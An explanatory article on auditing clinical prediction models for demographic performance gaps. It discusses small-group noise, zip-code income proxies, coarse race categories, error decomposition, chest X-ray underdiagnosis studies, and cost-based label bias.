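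Ordinary confidence intervals don't solve the problem. Many auditors use the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws patients at random from the test data and recalculates the result. Redrawing adds a second round of sampling error to the one already in the test data. In the example, this roughly doubles the amount to subtract, from 0.0032 to 0.0063. Lum and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets in which 100 groups had identical true performance. The usual 95% bootstrap interval never included the correct variance of zero, but after they subtracted both rounds of error, the interval included it more than 99% of the time.

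The correction also changed the conclusion in a real, nonmedical dataset. Lum and colleagues used 1994 US census records to train a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The model's sensitivity seemed to differ clearly among five racial groups and among eight age groups, but after the correction both intervals included zero. The test data included about 15 people over 85 (0.1%), compared with about 130 in the smallest racial group. Small groups can therefore inflate an age gap as easily as a racial one if an auditor uses narrow enough age bands.

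### Small groups make rankings unreliable

With very few positive cases, a single patient can change which attribute ranks first. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, describe how error rates jump from one value to another in small samples. A group with four positive cases can only have a false negative rate of 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1, and a group with none has no false negative rate. Briscoe and colleagues propose a test that compares a small group's result with the results that chance would produce if the model worked equally well for that group and a larger reference group.

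The HIV audit, in which sex ranked first and race last, shows why such a test is useful. The model missed 3 of the 4 women who died. If its true FNR for women were one in three, the rate observed for men, it would still miss at least three of four women about 11% of the time, so the evidence is too weak to rank sex first.

In *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance*, the racial gap ranked first, but it came from comparing 20 participants with 131. The 20 included eight Black participants, three American Indian or Alaska Native, two Asian, and seven of another race or more than one race. The sex comparison was much more even, with 74 women and 77 men. For predictions of a lapse within the next day, the credible interval for the racial gap was about five times as wide as the one for the sex gap.

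When the model predicts two weeks ahead, early enough to give patients time to arrange support, it becomes unclear whether the racial gap or the sex gap is larger. The racial gap in AUC was 0.130 (95% credible interval 0.058 to 0.208), and the sex gap was 0.098 (0.073 to 0.125). The intervals may also be too narrow because they come from 30 test sets that reuse the same 151 people, so they can't fully reflect how the result would change with 20 different participants.

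A company faced the same difficulty when it audited its own product. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) examines software that helps insurers decide whether to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. The software recommends approval or passes the case to a human reviewer, but never recommends denial. The researchers compared 7,166 of its recommendations with the decisions of trained nurses and counted every disagreement as an error. They treated a difference of 5 percentage points as large enough to matter.

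| Comparison | Cases | Difference in error rate, points | 95% confidence interval | Chance of detecting a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-White minus White | 920 | −0.6 | −4.8 to 3.7 | 51% |
| Female minus male | 6,505 | −0.5 | −1.7 to 0.7 | 100% |
| Aged 22–50 minus older | 6,786 | −0.5 | −1.7 to 0.7 | 100% |
| Lower minus higher socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 0.1 | −2.6 to 2.8 | 88% |

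Race has the largest difference in the table, by a tenth of a point. It also has by far the fewest cases, because the authors took race from the clinical documents, which stated it for only 13% of patients. After they adjusted for the insurer's guideline and one other attribute at a time, the interval for race ran from about −5 to 5 points or further. They rightly call the racial result inconclusive. Ranking the differences by size alone would have put race first, even though the evidence is compatible with no gap or with a gap of 5 points in either direction.

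The audit also combines unnecessary referrals to a reviewer, which can delay a patient's care, with mistaken approvals, which don't. The total error rates could match even if one racial group had more unnecessary referrals and the other had more mistaken approvals.

Groups defined by several attributes are even harder to test. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) looks for groups of patients on whom similarly accurate models disagree. It reports that 75% of groups defined by one attribute were large enough for a reliable test, compared with 31% of those defined by two attributes and none defined by three. The largest estimate came from a group with very uncertain results.

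### Zip codes shrink the income gap

Hospitals record each patient's race but rarely ask about income, so researchers often infer income from the patient's address. This puts some richer people in the low-income group and some poorer people in the higher-income group, which makes the two groups more alike.

Suppose that a model's true FNR is 30% for low-income patients and 20% for higher-income patients, a gap of 10 points. Suppose also that 60% of the patients labeled low-income really have low incomes, and 75% of those labeled higher-income really have higher incomes. The measured rates are then:

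- Labeled low-income: 0.60 × 30% + 0.40 × 20% = 26%
- Labeled higher-income: 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 20% = 22.5%

The measured gap shrinks to 3.5 points. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap times a multiplier, which is the sum of the two shares of correct labels minus one (here 0.60 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.35). If the labels were no better than guesses, the multiplier would be zero, and so would the measured income gap.

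Real labels are often no better than the ones in this example. *Comparisons of individual- and area-level socioeconomic status as proxies for individual-level measures* (Moss, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) compared household incomes with neighborhood incomes for about 2.8 million US adults, dividing both at the national median. Classifying adults by the income of their census tract, a small area used for Census Bureau statistics, put 38% of them in the wrong half. *Understanding individual health-related social needs in the context of area-level social determinants* tested three neighborhood indices in the Bronx against patients' own reports of social needs, and two of them did somewhat better. The table applies the formula to both sets of results.

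| What the address stands in for | Correct in the worse-off group | Correct in the better-off group | A true 10-point gap shrinks to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, in the example | 60% | 75% | 3.5 points |
| Household income, from census tract | 65% | 59% | 2.4 points |
| Household income, from county | 61% | 55% | 1.6 points |
| Social needs, from a Bronx neighborhood index | 78% | 62% | 4.0 points |

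Zip codes usually cover more people than census tracts, so they are probably a worse proxy for a patient's socioeconomic status. *Evaluating the Use of Zip Codes as a Proxy for Socioeconomic Status* tested them at a single joint-replacement center, using home values to measure wealth. Zip-code averages accounted for only 21% of the variation in home values among individual patients.

Differences in health also look smaller when income is measured by census tract instead of by household. In the data that Moss and colleagues analyzed, adults with household incomes above the median had 68% lower odds of dying within about seven years than other adults. When the researchers used census-tract income, the odds were only 22% lower. Age may explain part of this contrast, because retired people often have low incomes and a high risk of death, and the researchers did not adjust for age.

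A Canadian study did adjust for age and still found a large effect. In *Probabilistic bias analysis for exposure misclassification of household income by neighbourhood*, Davis, Banack and colleagues (2024) sorted 21,560 people with colorectal cancer into five income levels. Neighborhood income gave the correct level for only 21% to 37% of them, while random assignment would have been right about 20% of the time. By household income, the poorest fifth were 1.46 times as likely to die within five years as the richest fifth, but by neighborhood income they were only 1.18 times as likely. When the researchers used the known rates of mislabeling to correct the neighborhood figure, it rose to 1.42. A hospital that has only addresses could borrow such rates, but the correction may work less well on new patients, because Davis and colleagues tested it on the same people they used to calculate the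 rates.

Corrections of this size could make the income gap larger than the racial gap. For LACE in Maryland, where the researchers inferred income from zip codes, the measured FNR gap was 0.06 by income and 0.10 by race. With a multiplier of 0.35, the true income gap would be about 0.17. This is only an illustration, because the formula assumes that neighborhood makes no difference among people with the same income. If living in a poor area itself affects readmission, for instance because clinics are far away, the zip-code gap includes that effect and the formula would overcorrect. Poorly measured income also makes it harder to adjust a racial gap for income.

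Income gaps can look small even when participants report their own incomes. The alcohol study collected incomes this way and compared 49 people below the federal poverty line with 102 above it. Its income gap was still the smallest of the three, at 0.039 for predictions two weeks ahead. But the study was small, and its participants were volunteers. Their incomes ranged from nothing to $200,000, so splitting them only at the poverty line may hide differences among them.

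### Broad categories hide racial gaps

Race is also mislabeled. A merged group's error rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, so it falls between the lowest and highest of them. An audit that groups Chinese, Indian and Korean patients as "Asian" may find an ordinary error rate even if the model works badly for one of the three.

*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in about 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. Patients could choose a broad race category or a more specific one, which gave the researchers 26 specific groups within four broad ones. They tested five risk scores on three outcomes: admission to hospital, death or transfer to intensive care, and a return to the emergency department within 72 hours.

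Performance often varied more within a broad group than between broad groups. For several outcomes and metrics, the five Asian groups differed more from one another than the four broad groups (Asian, Black, White and Hispanic) did. For all three outcomes, the machine-learning models also performed worse for Brazilian patients, whom the hospital's coding counts as White, than for White patients as a whole. In all 12 combinations of broad group and outcome, at least one specific group had an FPR that differed significantly from the broad group's, even after a correction for the number of tests.

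Splitting patients into 26 groups also makes chance a problem again, because some groups are small. Korean patients made only 774 visits. About 3% of all visits led to a return within 72 hours, and at that rate Korean patients would have had roughly 23 positive cases. The significance tests make it unlikely that the differences are all noise, but the size of the spread within broad groups is less certain. Most patients also gave no specific group, including 92% of White patients, so the study provides little evidence about variation among White patients.

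### Missing and late records can distort racial gaps

Racial audits usually exclude patients whose race is missing, which can distort the results because these patients often differ from the rest. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) examined records for 5.3 million adults from more than 1,000 US primary-care practices. For 73% of them, race was entered in the database later than it could have been, and for more than half of all patients the delay was at least 60 days. These figures exclude about 900,000 people whose race was never recorded in a usable form.

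Patients whose race was recorded late were older and less healthy, and they visited their doctors more often. An early analysis therefore covers a healthier part of the population. Gosciak and colleagues reconstructed the figures available immediately after the first quarter of 2018, when the database held the race of only 59% of that quarter's patients. The early figures understated the share of Hispanic patients who had a common diabetes blood test by 5.6 percentage points. In Arkansas, the early figures showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but the complete records showed a difference of more than 5 percentage points.

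Delays can make racial gaps look larger or smaller. In the study, the size and direction of the error varied with the groups, the health measure and the place. Estimates were least accurate for individual practices, where 13% of those for racial groups were off by more than 10 points. The study measured illness and testing rather than the errors of prediction models, but a hospital auditing a model soon after installing it would have to use the same kind of records.

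Some analysts fill in missing race with a statistical guess based on a patient's name and address. Gosciak and colleagues found that this didn't reliably correct comparisons between racial groups. The guesses separated Hispanic patients from others very well, with an AUC of 0.94, but the AUC was only 0.68 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. This uneven performance can itself create a gap between groups.

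### What an audit must report to rank attributes

A fair ranking starts with using the same model, patients, threshold and metric for every attribute. The auditor should list the groups for each attribute and the comparisons planned in advance. When attributes have different numbers of groups, the corrected variance is a better measure for comparing them than the highest-minus-lowest gap.

An audit report should also state how each attribute was measured and how many patients had no recorded value for it. If the audit infers income from zip codes, the report should estimate how many people this misclassifies and give the corrected income gap if suitable data exist. For race, it should give the original categories as well as the merged ones, and compare patients whose race is missing with those whose race is known.

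Only positive cases count toward an FNR gap, so the report should give the number of positive cases in the smallest group, not just total patient numbers, and the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and 50 positive cases in each of two groups, an audit has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.22. Detecting a gap of 0.05 equally well takes about 1,000 positive cases per group, or 10,000 patients per group if one in ten has the outcome. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on synthetic patients only. They found that splitting the patients into five racial groups left about nine positive cases in the smallest group, enough to reliably detect a gap of 0.60 but not the measured gap of 0.27.

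Finally, the claim that race ranks first depends on the difference between two gaps, and that difference needs its own confidence interval. In the two-week alcohol model, the racial gap exceeded the sex gap by 0.032. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a rough 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.11. Since that interval includes zero, the study doesn't establish which gap is larger.

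## The view that the model is at fault

Developers decide which patients to train a model on, what form it takes and when to update it, and these choices can create a racial gap even if every record is correct and the groups have the same real risks. The training data may include too few Black patients, or developers may fit one formula to groups whose illnesses follow different patterns. The model may rely on features that happen to accompany illness in the training data, such as signs of which hospital took an X-ray. A hospital may use the model on patients from a different region or decade than those it was trained on. Developers can in principle fix all of these faults.

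### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's prediction error into three parts. If a developer trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of patients, the predictions for any one patient will scatter around an average.

- Variance is the scatter around that average. It tends to be large when the model has few similar patients to learn from.
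- Bias is the distance between the average and the best prediction that anyone could make from the recorded inputs. It is large when the formula is too rigid for a group, as when a straight line stands in for a curve. The word has its statistical meaning here and does not imply prejudice.
- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction would make, because the inputs leave the outcome partly uncertain.

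If error means the squared distance between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), the three parts simply add up. Write N, B and V for the noise, bias and variance in groups 0 and 1:

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Suppose patients in two groups, one large and one small, all have a true risk of 30%. In the large group, the predictions average 30% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. In the small group, they average 20% with a standard deviation of 10 points.

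| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.2100 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.2100 |
| Bias | 0 | (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.0100 |
| Variance | 0.02² = 0.0004 | 0.1² = 0.0100 |
| Total error | 0.2104 | 0.2300 |

The gap is about 0.02. The noise cancels out, so the whole gap comes from the model, half from a poor fit and half from a shortage of data. But if the small group had a true risk of 50%, its noise would be 0.25, and even a perfect model would have a gap of 0.04. A real difference in risk can therefore produce a larger gap than a bad model does.

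The same split works for flags, with extra weights on each part. Scatter can then reduce error, because a model that departs from a wrong typical prediction is right.

Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a developer can equalize the errors only by collecting more informative inputs or by making predictions for some patients less accurate than they could be. They favor better data and reject methods that randomize some predictions, because they consider this unethical in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is. Noise also depends partly on the developer's choice of inputs, because a new blood test may predict outcomes that the old inputs could not.

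Researchers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but bias and noise are harder to measure. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that both depend on the best possible model, which researchers usually don't have. Comparing two models on the same patients avoids part of this problem because the noise is the same for both. Splitting error into bias, variance and noise also assumes that the recorded outcome is true, so it can't detect errors in the label.

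### Telling a shortage of data from a poor formula

A learning curve shows how a group's error falls as the developer adds training patients. Chen and colleagues model it as

error = α · n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training patients from the group, α and β describe how quickly the error falls, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

Suppose a model's error in each of two groups is 0.10 + 1/√n, where n is the number of training patients from that group. A group with 10,000 patients has an error of 0.11, and a group with 400 has an error of 0.15. This gap of 0.04 comes entirely from a shortage of data, and recruiting more patients from the smaller group would close it. Now suppose both groups have 10,000 patients, but one group's error levels off at 0.14 instead of 0.10. The gap is again 0.04, but recruiting more patients would not close it because that group's error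 cannot fall below 0.14.

A curve that levels off could mean a poor formula or a noisy outcome. A developer can try to tell which by fitting a more flexible model, or a model for that group alone.

| What the developer sees | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The group's error keeps falling as its patients are added | Shortage of data | Recruit more patients from the group |
| The error levels off, but a flexible or group-specific model lowers it | Poor formula | Change the model |
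| The error levels off, and no model lowers it | Noise | Measure something new about the patients |

Fitting a separate model to each group can give misleading results when the groups are small. In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that separate models raised the error in both groups, because each model learned from fewer people. That increase doesn't prove that the shared formula was adequate.

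Their clearest learning curves come from a nonmedical task, predicting from census data who earns more than $50,000. The FNR gap between women and men shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. With the full training set, the FNR gap was 0.06 and the FPR gap was 0.08. The curves suggest that unlimited data would reduce the FNR gap to about 0.04 but leave the FPR gap unchanged. These projections are rough, since the margin of error on the women's FNR alone was 0.064.

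Chen and colleagues also studied deaths in intensive care, using notes from the first 48 hours of care for 25,879 adults at a Boston hospital. Their model, trained on the 10,000 most frequent words, predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.81. Its error differed among five racial and ethnic groups by more than chance would explain, with the lowest error for Hispanic patients and the highest for patients recorded as "other". Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates even though they died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%).

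Larger training sets lowered the error in every group and narrowed some of the gaps, so a shortage of data was part of the problem. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Hispanic patients had the lowest error even though they made up 3% of the data and White patients made up 71%.

The researchers then sorted the notes by topic to find where the gaps were widest. Error rates ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across the groups among cancer patients, and from 0.05 to 0.20 among heart patients. The researchers suggest collecting data on more such patients, or more details about each of them. These ranges are uncertain because the whole dataset contains only about 90 deaths among Hispanic patients, across all illnesses. The smaller groups also tended to have the most extreme error rates, as they would by chance.

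### Missed disease on chest X-rays

The best-known evidence against models comes from chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on 707,626 images from three US collections. The networks predict several diseases and the label "no finding", which means that the X-ray shows none of them. If a hospital used such a network to decide whom doctors see first, an ill patient labelled "no finding" would wait longer. The researchers therefore compared each group's underdiagnosis rate, which is the share of ill patients who got this label. This is the FPR for "no finding", but it serves the same purpose as an FNR for disease.

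Only one of the three collections, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, included patients' race and insurance. In that collection, underdiagnosis was more common among Black and Hispanic patients, women, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. In a collection from the National Institutes of Health, by contrast, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80.

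The groups whose disease was missed more often also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the networks selectively label these patients healthy, because a network that was simply less accurate for them would make more errors of both kinds. But a shared threshold produces the same pattern whenever one group's "no finding" scores are generally higher than another's. The authors also suspect causes beyond the networks. They expect other algorithms to give similar results because the disparities "probably originate from the data", and they worry that networks will amplify underdiagnosis by doctors.

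More recent studies of MIMIC-CXR find the widest gaps by age, not race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports gaps of up to 30 percentage points between adults under 40 and those over 80. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) finds that the problem persists in a foundation model, a newer type of large network trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. The model's underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

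### Recognizing race from an image

These X-ray networks never received the patient's recorded race, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that a network can infer it from the image. They trained networks to predict self-reported race from several kinds of scan, a task radiologists generally consider close to impossible. On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.96 to 0.98. It was 0.87 to 0.90 for chest CT scans from outside hospitals, and 0.81 for mammograms.

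The researchers found no obvious explanation for how the networks predicted race from X-rays. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached only 0.65. In most cases, the networks predicted race almost as well from one-ninth of an X-ray as from the whole image. They also succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

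Results for other kinds of data vary. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race much less accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, and that their performance did not carry over well to another institution. It attributes the predictions to other characteristics that differ between racial groups. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

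Gichoya and colleagues say they established no new gaps in performance, but they also write that models "appear to make use of this capability" in ways that affect health. Their experiments don't support the second claim, because they trained networks to identify race and did not test whether disease networks rely on it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, use an analogy to explain the difference between containing information and using it. A network that sorts objects by color may compute features from which a second program could work out the objects' shapes, even if the first network doesn't sort by shape. Similarly, a disease network's features may contain information about race that has no effect on its diagnoses. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examine this distinction in newer models in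 *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, describe when this information becomes dangerous. They start from a basic rule of probability. For an image x, a diagnosis y and a group a,

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

Given the image, the chance of the diagnosis is an average of the chances in each group, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to that group. The network can learn a separate rule for each group if the image makes the group obvious, but otherwise it applies the same blend of rules to everyone.

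In an experiment first published in 2023, Jones and Glocker found that the harm done by mislabeled records can depend on how well a network recognizes a patient's group. They relabeled a random quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy in datasets of X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans, then trained networks on these labels and tested them on the original ones. The false labels did no statistically significant harm when a network's AUC for identifying the group was below 0.9, because the network learned the right rule from the other group. When the group was easier to identify, accuracy fell mainly for the mislabeled group. The AUC for race was 0.94 to 0.95 in two chest X-ray collections, so these networks are vulnerable to mislabeling that affects one racial group.

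### Removing the shortcut and changing hospitals

Yang and colleagues looked for evidence that disease networks use demographic information as a shortcut. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the disease, demographic attribute, algorithm and settings. They measured how well each disease network's internal features predicted the patient's demographic group. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), networks whose features predicted race better tended to have larger racial gaps in FNR, with a correlation of 0.71. For age and the "no finding" label, the correlation was 0.82.

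A correlation like this is suggestive but not conclusive, because some training settings may separately strengthen the demographic signal and widen the gap. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes routinely checking new models with the same kind of comparison.

Yang and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcuts. Some of their methods strip demographic information from the features, and others give more weight to groups for which the network performs badly. On new patients from the same Boston hospital, these methods narrowed the gaps with little loss of AUC. In predicting an enlarged heart, for example, ordinary networks had an FNR gap of 20 points between the oldest and youngest adults, and the best methods closed it. However, for "no finding", networks with smaller racial gaps in error tended to have larger racial gaps in calibration, as expected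 from the conflict between equal error rates and equal calibration.

The improvement often didn't carry over to other hospitals. The researchers compared gaps in Boston with gaps in other collections for 16 combinations of disease and attribute. In five, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. A network trained on CheXpert, the Stanford collection, had almost no gap between men and women at Stanford. In Boston it missed disease more often, by 3.9 points in women and 0.8 in men.

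Choosing the network whose features revealed the least about patients' demographics led, on average, to smaller gaps in new hospitals than choosing one for its small gaps in Boston. The evidence on race is limited despite the number of networks tested. Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race, so every test of whether a racial gap carries over involves the same two US hospitals.

A proof by Jones and Glocker helps explain these results. If signs of race in an X-ray help predict the diagnoses recorded at a hospital, removing those signs makes predictions worse for similar patients there. If the signs don't help, a well-trained network won't use them anyway, so there is nothing to remove. Removal can have an effect without doing harm only if the new patients differ from the training patients, for instance because race and diagnosis are linked at the training hospital but not at the new one.

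### Gaps that change over time

Patients and medical practice also change within a hospital, so a gap can appear years after a developer finishes a model. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.7 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained models on the 2013 operations to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The models did not use patients' race as an input.

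Only the pneumonia model developed a wider racial gap in accuracy, the share of patients it classified correctly. In 2013 it was 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients. Accuracy then fell in both groups, but it fell so much faster for Black patients that the model became less accurate for them, by more than 1.3 points. The readmission model lost the most accuracy overall, but its racial gap stayed stable. Racial gaps in calibration were also mostly stable in all three models.

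The researchers ran a second version of each model, which they updated whenever its calibration slipped. They updated the pneumonia model four times, which improved accuracy for both racial groups but didn't close the new gap. This is probably because each update applied a single correction to everyone's predicted risk, so a Black patient and a White patient with the same score before the update still had the same score afterward.

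The differences by sex were larger than those by race. At the start, the pneumonia model's FNR was 18 points higher for women than for men, but only 3 points higher for White patients than for Black patients. The racial difference could easily be due to chance. The estimate of the difference by sex is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 34 points, because women had fewer than 8% of the operations in 2013. Without updates, the accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models.

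These results show that checking a model once, before a hospital starts using it, is not enough, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the drift. An aging formula could widen the accuracy gap, but so could a change in how often each group gets pneumonia or in how doctors record it. The researchers also tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe the study as exploratory.

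### The reply that the datasets differ

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue that the original X-ray study can't show that the networks are biased. Racial groups in the datasets differ in age and in how often they are ill. Among women under 40 in CheXpert, 21% of Black patients and 15% of White patients had no finding, compared with 9% and 7% of women over 40. If every group has the same threshold, such differences can give one group more "no finding" results, both right and wrong, even if the same signs on an X-ray mean the same thing in every group. Developers can correct for these differences by rebalancing the data or adjusting thresholds. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raise a related objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

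Mistaken labels are harder to deal with. Suppose doctors overlooked disease in some Black patients and recorded them as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random, so the training and test data would contain the same kinds of mistakes. A network that had learned to repeat these mistakes would agree with the test labels and look fair, while one that correctly detected the disease would look unfair. Assuming the test labels are correct doesn't help, because the training labels would then be correct too, and the network would have had no mistakes to learn.

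This argument shows that the gaps are hard to interpret, but mistaken test labels alone can't explain the gaps in the study. A network that detected disease that the labels overlooked would appear to raise more false alarms, but the groups with the most missed disease had fewer false alarms.

Glocker and colleagues tested the effect of the other differences directly by resampling the test patients so that the racial groups matched in size, age and frequency of disease. The table shows the share of ill patients whom the networks missed before and after resampling. This share is the underdiagnosis rate for "no finding" and the FNR for pleural effusion.

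| Collection and label | Black, before | White, before | Black, after | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, "no finding" | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| MIMIC-CXR, "no finding" | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Rebalancing removed the "no finding" gap in CheXpert and most of it in MIMIC-CXR. Much of the apparent racial gap therefore came from differences in age and illness. Black patients in CheXpert were, on average, five to eight years younger than White and Asian patients. But the pleural effusion gap did not shrink in either collection.

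The researchers also tested each network on the other hospital's patients. The gaps stayed much the same whichever collection the network was trained on, which suggests that they come from the test patients rather than from something the network learned at one hospital. But both collections come from US hospitals, and similar software produced their labels, so the two networks could have learned the same flaw.

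A gap that age or illness explains can still be harmful. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued that hospitals should want equal underdiagnosis rates even where disease is rarer in one group, because patients whose disease is missed are at a disadvantage whatever the reason.

### Evidence that would show the model is the cause

The most direct way to test whether the model is at fault is to change only the model. When two models make predictions for the same patients, the noise and the labels are identical, so any difference between their gaps must come from the models. Refitting the CMS readmission formula to local patients provided good evidence of this kind, because it narrowed the racial gap in FNR and raised the AUC. A narrower gap alone would not be enough, because a developer can also narrow a gap by making predictions worse for the better-off group.

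The test patients also need labels that don't share the training data's mistakes. For X-rays, several radiologists could reread the images without knowing the patients' race, or researchers could use diagnoses that later tests confirmed. The datasets in these studies instead use software to extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. According to Bernhardt and colleagues, the CheXpert "no finding" labels scored only 0.76 out of 1 on a measure of agreement with radiologists.

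The pleural effusion gap is the strongest remaining candidate for a fault in the X-ray networks, because it persisted after rebalancing by age and disease frequency. However, the rebalancing did not match patients on severity, and smaller amounts of fluid are harder to see. Radiologists could reread the X-rays of Black patients whose effusions the networks missed. The networks would be at fault if the radiologists saw clear signs of fluid, but the labels would be the more likely problem if they saw none.

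## The view that the records misstate patients' needs

A model can predict its target outcome equally well for every racial group and still lead to less help for the sickest patients. Hospital and insurance records show what care people received, and equally ill people can receive very different amounts. If doctors test, diagnose or treat one group less than its illnesses warrant, the records make that group look healthier than it is. Label bias is this kind of error in the outcome a model learns to predict. Better modeling can't remove it, because a model that fits the records more closely also reproduces more of their errors.

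Checking a model's predictions against the same records will not reveal label bias, so the evidence for this view comes mostly from studies with a second measure of illness.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems run care-management programs that offer patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems and insurers use commercial scores to choose patients. Industry estimates put the number of people scored each year at about 200 million.

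*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary-care patients, all insured. The hospital automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The score drew on the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year.

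By the standard of cost, the score worked about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients with the same score were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. If R is the score, C the next year's costs and H a measure of illness, the finding is:

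E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at a given score. Their blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their diabetes was worse, with HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, 0.6 percentage points higher. They had more severe kidney disease and anemia as well.

The score failed because equally ill patients had different costs. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty can keep insured people from care if they lack transport or can't leave work, and that discrimination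 or distrust can affect what happens once they see a doctor. The study doesn't separate these causes, but under any of them, a model that predicts costs accurately will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient.

### What changing the label achieved

Of the patients above the 97th percentile, 17.7% were Black. In a simulation, the researchers replaced White patients above this threshold, one at a time, with sicker Black patients from below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

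A retrained model would probably produce a smaller change. The simulation uses patients' actual illnesses, which no model can predict perfectly. It also never gives a place to a sick White patient below the threshold, so it favors Black patients more than a rule that picks the sickest patients would.

The researchers tested the effect of the label more directly by training three new models on the hospital's own patients. The models differed only in their labels, and their inputs again excluded race. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

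| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Replacing total costs with chronic conditions as the target nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7%. The patients selected this way were sicker but had lower costs, which matters to a hospital that runs the program partly to save money. But the researchers point out that these programs mainly prevent health crises that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, and that they raise some other kinds of spending. Total cost is therefore a questionable target even for a hospital that only wants to save money. The count of chronic conditions, however, includes only conditions that a doctor has recorded.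 If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, even 26.7% is too low.

Doctors made the final decisions about enrollment, but they corrected little of the gap. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health.

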